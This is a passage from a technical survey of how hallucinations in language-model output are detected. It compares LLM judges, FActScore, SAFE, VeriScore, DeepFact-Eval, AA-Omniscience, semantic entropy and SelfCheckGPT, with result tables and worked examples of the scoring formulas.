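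Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored the outputs on average only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness when the data were counterfactual. For DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the difference was 0.18 points. A judge's scores cannot show whether the models that wrote the sentences or the judge caused such a gap, so the researchers also scored 648 outputs by hand. The table shows how much higher Kimi K3's average score was than theirs.

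| Data | Kimi K3's score minus the human score |
|---|---|
| Factual | +0.35 |
| Fictional | +0.25 |
| Counterfactual | +0.16 |

Kimi K3's scores were too high everywhere, especially when the data were true. The difference between +0.35 and +0.16 is several times the 0.05-point gap in its scores, so its bias could account for that whole gap. The hand-scored sample deliberately included more poor outputs than usual, so the two figures are hard to compare exactly.

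Agreement also depended on the judge. On 108 outputs that the researchers had not used to adjust the instructions, weighted kappa was 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.35 for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.76, but using it for all 102,492 outputs would have cost too much.

These effects are small compared with GPT-4o's losses on swapped references, perhaps because the facts were obscure and judges had little knowledge that could conflict with the source. When Kochelka and colleagues asked Kimi K3 to classify the sentences, it called 44% of the factual ones counterfactual.

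### Remedies

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4o, and the table shows how many points of accuracy the model still lost when the reference changed.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
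| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |

Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference removed about a third of the loss from random swaps, so unclear instructions were part of the problem. This instruction helped much less with plausible swaps. Asking for reasoning first reduced the loss from plausible swaps but increased it for random swaps, because GPT-4o used the extra steps to argue against the reference.

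Asking a judge about faithfulness and truth separately is not enough either. The judges in FHSumBench gave two verdicts, and GPT-4o still mislabelled most of the true additions, so the researchers also tried supplying separate evidence. In their best method, the judge splits the summary into claims, checks each one against the article, and looks up whatever is missing in a collection of short descriptions. This raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.46 to 0.50, but GPT-4o recognised only slightly more true additions and missed more false ones. With the same method, Qwen2.5 72B recognised 48% of true additions, up from 18%, but correctly labelled only 52% of the summaries without additions, down from 76%.

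The outside evidence in this test was not independent of the judge. Wikidata, a public database of facts, covered only 36% of the names in the summaries, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the descriptions. Of 50 sampled descriptions, 94% were accurate. The researchers also tried four pairs of fully separate detectors, one for faithfulness and one for factuality. None of the pairs scored above 0.39 or recognised more than about a quarter of the true additions. FActScore, the factuality detector in two of the pairs, found an entry for only 55% of the names.

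Cheng and colleagues added an entailment model's verdict to the judges' prompts. This made the judges better at recognising incomplete evidence, but also more likely to reject complete evidence.

The largest improvement came from training. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on each claim twice, once with the full document and the right verdict, and once with the supporting sentences removed and "not enough information" as the right answer. Because a document may contain support that annotators did not mark, they first used three other language models to look for more supporting sentences to remove. Tang and colleagues removed sentences in a similar way to train MiniCheck.

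After this training, the relative drop on the Wikipedia claims rose from 44% to 99%. Ordinary training on the same claims, always with the evidence present, reduced the drop to 11%. The two trained models had almost the same accuracy with the full document (95.7% and 96.2%), so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

The new behavior carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, with drops of 92% to 96%. On the climate claims, however, accuracy with full evidence was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. The tests covered only missing evidence, so they do not show whether a model trained this way would accept a source that contradicts its own knowledge, as the judges with swapped references had to do.

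## FActScore and SAFE: checking claims against outside evidence

Many outputs have no source to compare them with. For example, someone who asks a model for a biography supplies only a name. An LLM judge that relies on its own knowledge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the biography. FActScore and SAFE are meant to detect factuality errors using outside evidence, which FActScore finds in Wikipedia and SAFE finds on the web.

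### How FActScore scores a biography

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements that Wikipedia can settle. A single verdict on a whole biography would be too crude. Even a verdict on each sentence would be, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The automatic version of FActScore has four steps:

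1. A language model splits the biography into claims with one piece of information each.
2. A search step fetches Wikipedia passages relevant to each claim.
3. Another model reads the passages and the claim, then answers "true" or "false".
4. The program calculates the share of claims marked true.

For a biography y and a knowledge source C, the score is:

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y)

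A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the people it wrote about. A model can therefore raise its score by declining difficult names or by writing less. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong month of birth lowers the score as much as a false claim of a criminal conviction.

The biographies had about 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 claims on average. Checking each claim against five passages, as *MiniCheck* points out, requires 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. Checking a biography by hand cost Min and colleagues $4.

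The FActScore paper compares automatic scores with human labels for biographies that three systems wrote about 183 people. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. The table gives the percentage of claims that each method counted as supported.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT as judge, no evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
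| ChatGPT as judge, with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama 7B with passages and a word-probability check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

When ChatGPT checked claims in biographies it had written, without outside evidence, it accepted 90% of them, although people found support for only 58%. Giving it Wikipedia passages removed most of this overestimate.

Min and colleagues report an error of under 2% in the average score, using the best method for each system. The Llama method was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. Mistakes on individual claims can also cancel out in an average, so a small average error is good enough for a developer comparing models but doesn't mean the method can reliably show a reader which sentence is wrong.

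### SAFE and its agreement with human raters

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024. It replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, which requires some extra steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, as in FActScore.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" needs the film's title before anyone can search for it.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
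4. It writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE's verdict was correct in 76. The SAFE paper called this "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not a professional fact checker.

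SAFE and the human raters also had different evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) note in *VeriScore* that Wei and colleagues evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. The raters of those biographies had to use preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the whole web. A rater could therefore correctly mark a claim as missing from Wikipedia while SAFE correctly found it elsewhere, so the 76% partly reflects SAFE's wider search. A sample of disagreements also misses mistakes that SAFE and the raters shared.

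*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and each claim received the majority label. The table compares FActScore and SAFE with BAFE, the paper's own detector.

| Detector | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
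| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's main limitation was that it checked claims against only one Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the correct claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected it because Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director, although the film's page does.

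BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs a single web search for any claim that Wikipedia does not support. It did better than SAFE while using a fifth as many searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that short extracts from web pages could mislead the judge because they lacked context. However, if Wikipedia wrongly supports a claim, BAFE accepts it without searching the web.

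Methods that extract and verify claims one at a time can take over 100 seconds per answer, so speed is still a concern when developers need to score thousands of answers. To reduce this time, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in an answer together.

### F1 at K: giving credit for length

FActScore measures only precision, which here means the share of an answer's claims that have support, not the share of a detector's flags that are correct. A model could get a perfect score by stating one safe fact. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall, which requires a target number of supported claims, K. With S supported and U unsupported claims:

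precision = S / (S + U)

recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If S is 0, F1 at K is 0. Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.625 and its F1 is 0.70. The table compares it with a shorter and a longer answer.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1 at 64 |
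|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Long | 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The long answer scores highest despite having 36 unsupported claims. If K were 32, the medium answer would score highest, at 0.89. F1 at K therefore depends on a judgement about how much a good answer should contain, and it can give a higher score to an answer with more errors.

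Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they tested, which was 32 for one set of fact-heavy questions and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Because K varies in these ways, scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

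Answer length had a large effect on scores. Song and colleagues gave one version of GPT-3.5 an average score of 56.0 and a later version 43.5, and attribute the drop to shorter answers, about 9 sentences instead of 16. Yet longer answers tend to be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 words, 94.5% of the claims had support, compared with 90.5% at around 500 words. This seems to happen because the model runs out of facts it knows well. Earlier errors seem to contribute little, since planting one in the first sentence barely affected the accuracy of what followed.

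### Errors in splitting

Splitting a response badly into claims can distort its score before any search takes place. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a remark about Longwood House, a museum devoted to Napoleon: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it ranks among the best such museums, and that it does so worldwide. A single fact can then count several times. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", a trivially true claim that inflates the score. Its relevance filter was meant to remove such material, but Song and colleagues found that it removed 11% of 211 claims and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

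*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that splitting can also introduce information the text never stated or leave out claims it did state. If the splitter omits a false claim, later steps can't catch it. The same biography can get different FActScores depending on the splitting method.

Splitting statements too little causes the opposite problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that if a statement with several parts was not split, the verifier often accepted it even when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

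Some statements lose meaning when split into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation does not show that the victory strengthened the reputation. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) addresses a related loss of meaning by giving the verifier each small claim together with its context.

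Splitting claims into parts made little difference to MiniCheck's accuracy, and other results are mixed. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several studies in which the effect varied with the length of the text and the strength of the verifier. A later explanation, in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), is that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Splitting can make no difference, or make results worse, when the evidence was gathered for the whole claim or the verdicts are unreliable.

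### Claims that nobody can verify

FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as a claim to check. This works for most biographies but not for ordinary conversation, which contains opinions, examples and comparisons. One answer in Song and colleagues' tests compared the plant pigment betacyanin to "a superhero cape". No web page will confirm this comparison, so it would count as an error.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. It reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting, so it needs no separate step to replace pronouns. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. VeriScore extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence from fictional stories, compared with 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction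 books.

With this approach, VeriScore does not check advice. A sentence telling a patient to double a dose describes no event or state, so it could go unchecked, even though it may be the most dangerous sentence in the answer. A high VeriScore is therefore evidence only about the part of the answer that the program checked.

### "Not found" is different from "false"

Like MiniCheck, all these detectors end with a faithfulness check, with the retrieved page as the source. Using the result to judge whether a claim is true assumes that the page is right and that the search would have found support for the claim if it were true.

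That second assumption often fails. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims by language models with up to ten search results each.

| Verdict on the claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Some part neither supported nor contradicted | 128 | 40% |
| Some part both supported and contradicted | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore groups the 144 claims in the last three rows as "unsupported", but the search results contradicted only 9 of them, about 6%. Song and colleagues then examined 15 of the unsettled claims more closely. Two were too vague to check. The full web page confirmed a third, that Google maintains the programming framework Angular, but the short extract had left this fact out. Further searching weakly contradicted one more claim and left the other eleven unsettled.

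FActScore's results need the same caution, because the claims that lower a score are not always false. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, but more than half of the missing 28.5 points came from claims that annotators had marked irrelevant, some of them copied from search results about something else. Only about 12% of its claims were relevant and unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of these and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13. Another seven were mostly claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if true, such as an appearance in a well-known film. Five were subjective remarks, three were labelling mistakes, and the other two involved an irrelevant statement and an error in Wikipedia.

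A claim's absence from a collection of documents is good evidence against it when the collection is nearly complete. If a full database of a court's judgments doesn't contain a case, the case probably does not exist. Absence is weak evidence on topics that few people write about. For example, one of the seven claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which could easily be true without appearing in Wikipedia.

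When a claim is about private information, such as the metformin dose in the patient note, a lack of supporting evidence does not show that the claim is wrong, because a web search would not support the correct dose either.

A detector can report these outcomes separately. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports written by AI, instructs its checker to give one verdict on whether the cited source supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Each verdict can be "insufficient material", and the instructions state that "failed acquisition is not contradiction".

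### Conflicting and unreliable pages

FActScore assumes that its knowledge source does not contradict itself, and so does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. Wikipedia mostly satisfies this assumption, but one article contradicted itself about how many awards for best debut director Sajid Nadiadwala had won for the film *Kick*. A table correctly listed one, while the text credited him with several. The verdict on PerplexityAI's claim that he had won several depended on which passage the search returned.

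A detector that searches the open web needs a rule for conflicting evidence. VeriScore accepts a claim only if some result supports every part of it and none contradicts any part. This is stricter than MiniCheck's rule, under which one supporting document is enough. The stricter rule guards against accepting a false claim because one bad page supports it, but it can also reject a true claim because one bad page contradicts it. Neither rule considers how trustworthy or recent a page is. In Song and colleagues' sample, only 2% of claims had conflicting evidence, so the choice of rule would matter little there. It matters more for disputed subjects, and Min and colleagues say that FActScore is unsuitable where sources frequently conflict.

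A citation is not a reliable sign that a sentence is supported. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations.

### True claims that mislead

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception, and they give an example of a serious omission. A biography of Mary I of England describes how she was declared illegitimate and lost her place in the line of succession. Its precision is high even though it omits the central event of her life, how she regained her place and came to the throne.

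Order and emphasis can mislead too. Suppose a summary states that a patient began taking metformin in March and that her kidney function declined in April. Both statements may be true, but a reader will probably infer that the drug caused the decline. The text never states this, so the splitter has no such claim to extract. F1 at K doesn't help either, because it counts supported claims regardless of their importance.

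### Checking long research reports

Current AI systems can search the web for many minutes and write a report with hundreds of claims, often about technical literature. The usual way to check such a report is to compare each claim with the source it cites. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has an LLM judge score each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. It calls the result "factuality", but the score measures faithfulness to the cited pages. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method skips uncited claims and accepts claims whose source is outdated, disputed or selectively chosen.

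DeepFact-Eval is a detector that searches beyond the sources a report cites. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks detailed questions about each document, because a summary may omit the detail needed to judge a claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

The table gives results on 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields. All the detectors used GPT-4.1 except in the last row.

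| Detector | Accuracy | Supported claims passed | Passed claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as the first four detectors. SAFE flagged 59% of the supported claims. It judges short extracts from search results, but the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a paper, and SAFE tends to label a claim "unsupported" when it finds no direct match. GPT-Researcher, a general research program that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, accepted nearly every supported claim, but it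 also accepted many false ones because it had found documents on the same topic.

DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

Even specialists found the claims difficult to label. Huang and colleagues recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise to check reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The experts labelled 60.8% of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 were planted errors, the experts must have missed many of them.

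The researchers then compared the experts' labels with the output of AI detectors. When the two differed, an expert reviewed the detector's evidence and decided whether to change the label. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. When an expert had been right and the detector wrong, the expert kept the right answer about five times out of six.

This procedure improved the labels but may have favoured DeepFact-Eval, which was the challenger in two of the three rounds. Experts accepted some of the final labels because they found its arguments convincing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can tune labels to a challenger's style of reasoning, and they plan further expert checks. Their tests on older collections have a similar bias, because reviewing only the cases where a detector disagrees with the labels can raise its score but never lower it.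 After such a review, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

### When an answer key exists

Checking is much simpler when the right answers are already written down. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A grader only has to compare each answer with the key, without splitting it into claims or searching for evidence.

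The test treats declining to answer as better than answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, launched in October 2026, reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for equal numbers right and wrong.
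- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and refusals.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%, so its hallucination rate would be about 57% (12 / 21), even though it has the best net score. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The third lowest is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

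A model can have a low hallucination rate and very little knowledge, as a comparison of two models on 100 questions shows. Model A has roughly the figures of Claude Fable 5.2, and model B is an invented model that usually declines to answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 77 |
| Net score | 67 | 17 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
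| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | 13% | 13% |

The two models are wrong equally often when they give an answer, even though Model B has a much lower hallucination rate. Bang and colleagues used "hallucination rate" for the measure in the last row, so the same term can refer to very different numbers.

Models have improved quickly on this test. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. The best score has since risen to 67, which understates the progress because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. There is little sign that models have memorised the published questions. When the new version launched, the average net score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

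An answer key covers only questions written in advance. It can help a buyer choose a model, but it cannot flag an error in a new biography or new medical advice. Grading also measures agreement with the key, so if the key is wrong or out of date, a model loses points for giving the right answer.

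## Semantic entropy: looking for answers that change when the question is repeated

FActScore and SAFE need outside evidence, and AA-Omniscience needs an answer key. A user with a new question may have neither, but a detector can still ask the model the question several times and check whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known measure of this kind, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is high when the model's answers differ in meaning and zero when they all mean the same thing. Calculating it requires no source or evidence about the world, so it does not directly test faithfulness or factuality.

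Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with details that should not matter, such as the random numbers used to pick each word. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes give the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

### From ten answers to one number

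The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Another language model (GPT-3.5 in most of the tests) compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups.

Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "Paris" entails "a city in France" but not the reverse, so the two belong in different groups. The comparison includes the question because the word "Paris" means little without it.

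With p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability of each group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...)

The full version calculates these probabilities from those the model assigned to its words. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works with commercial models whose word probabilities aren't available. The two versions performed about equally well. The table shows the discrete version applied to ten answers. Entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

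| How the ten answers group | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 | 0.90 |
| All ten differ | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 |

Older measures calculated entropy over exact wordings, so they counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. A model can therefore get a high uncertainty score even when it consistently names the correct capital of France. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answers all stated, in different words, that refineries and power plants belong to the industrial sector. The wording-based measure flagged this as a confabulation, while semantic entropy correctly did not.

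Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put these compatible answers in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain.

Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. If ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees, and it does not show which group is right, if any. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested two related sampling methods on prepared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Their AUROCs were between 0.425 and 0.541, about chance level, as we would expect of a score that does not depend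 on which answer is being judged. Aiersilan attributes these results to the design of the test, not the methods.

### Long answers and SelfCheckGPT

A biography contains many facts, and a second attempt at it may start with the person's family instead of their career. Comparing whole texts would mistake this difference in order for uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore check each claim separately:

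1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. It writes six questions that each claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions.

This requires 18 new answers for every claim. Including the original claim makes the score depend on what the model wrote. If the three new answers agree with one another but not with the claim, they form a group of three and the claim forms a group of one, so the entropy is 0.56. It would be 0 if the claim were left out.

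The researchers tested this version on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little online coverage. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea without writing questions. The model produces the whole text several more times, and the detector compares each sentence of the original with every new version. In the entailment variant, a sentence's score is the average probability that a new version contradicts it. If four of five new biographies clearly give a different birth year, the sentence with the original year scores about 0.8. Other variants compare words, use BERTScore, or generate and answer questions. *Black-Box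 Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses the entailment variant as its baseline because that variant performs better than the other three.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims in another way. It sorts 25 new answers by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of those three groups. A weakness of this rule is that if all 25 answers contradict the claim, they form one group and the entropy is 0, just as if they had all entailed it. SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant would give the same claim its highest score.

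### Results from 2024

The main tests used 400 questions from each of five collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school mathematics). Six open models answered them: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral. All six have long since been superseded. GPT-4 decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

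| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer as an error, including those the model gave consistently, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is reasonable, but 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid all false answers.

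### Falsehoods that a model repeats

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer all ten times. The semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Even if the model gives a particular wrong answer only 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

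Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how the frequency of self-consistent errors changes with model size. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy therefore cannot detect a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

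Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer will appear to make a self-consistent error. Better models would be marked wrong in this way more often, which could account for part of the trend.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two collections.

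| Method | Self-consistent errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The top row follows largely from the definitions, because sorting errors by whether the samples agree is nearly the same as sorting them by semantic entropy. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so have higher semantic entropy than errors that never vary. The other two rows are more informative because both methods did worse on self-consistent errors even though neither measures disagreement between samples.

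A second model can expose many of these errors. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model is less likely to help with widespread misconceptions, which both models may have learned.

### When the model has a source to read

SQuAD's questions come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because models given them made too few mistakes to study. The 0.790 score is therefore not evidence that semantic entropy can detect faithfulness errors.

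Suppose a doctor gives a model the patient note from earlier and asks for the metformin dose. If the model misreads "twice daily" as "once daily" every time, its answers are unfaithful but have zero entropy. If it alternates between "500 mg twice daily" and "1,000 mg a day in two doses", both answers are faithful, but the entropy will be above zero if the entailment model doesn't recognize that the doses are equal. This problem is worse for summaries, because two faithful summaries can include different facts, and then neither entails the other. If the note is outdated, ten answers that faithfully repeat the old dose will have zero entropy although the dose is wrong.

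*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposed five rules for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a document. In the paper's example, a model names Manchester United's stadium, first from memory and then with a document that says it is Old Trafford. The model's uncertainty should fall if it keeps or switches to "Old Trafford", and rise if it keeps or switches to "Wembley". If the document is irrelevant and the answer stays the same, the uncertainty should barely change.

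The tested methods, including semantic entropy, satisfied only two of the five rules and broke the other three in most cases. Adjusting the scores to fit the rules more closely improved their AUROCs. But the rules assume that the document is correct, so they treat faithfulness and factuality as the same. With an outdated patient note, the rules would require the model to become more confident in the wrong dose.

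In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) mainly tested perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the words of an answer on average. A high value should indicate an answer that the retrieved passages don't support. They used four models and two question collections, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and then tested on RAGTruth.

| Answers tested | Perplexity's AUROC |
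|---|---|
| Planted errors, all eight combinations of model and collection | 0.81–0.91 |
| Natural answers from one passage, Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA | 0.29 |
| Natural answers from two passages, same combination | 0.75 |
| Natural answers from one passage, Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD | 0.20 |
| Natural answers from two passages, same combination | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth questions, average of four models | 0.58 |

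Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on the planted errors in six of the eight combinations.

When the only passage lacked the key fact, the models often supplied it from parametric knowledge. They assigned these answers high probability, so perplexity ranked them as less likely to be errors than supported answers. The labels recorded only whether the passage supported an answer, so many of the unsupported answers could be true. The two lowest figures are also imprecise because each comes from 100 answers, of which only 29 (Gemma) and 7 (Qwen) were supported.

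The RAGTruth result is the best guide to ordinary use because its errors occurred naturally rather than being planted. Combining perplexity with other measures raised the AUROC on RAGTruth to only 0.64. SelfCheckGPT also did poorly on RAGTruth's questions in the tests by Chen and colleagues. On this evidence, measures of uncertainty are a poor substitute for comparing an answer with its source.

### How labels change the rankings

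To test a detector on questions like those in TriviaQA, researchers need to know which of the model's answers are wrong. There are usually too many to check by hand, so they use an automatic rule to compare each one with a short reference answer. A common rule is to count an answer as an error if its ROUGE-L score, based on shared word sequences, falls below a threshold.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors under this rule and under labels from GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table gives average AUROCs. The detectors EigenScore and effective rank measure how varied a model's activations are.

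| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

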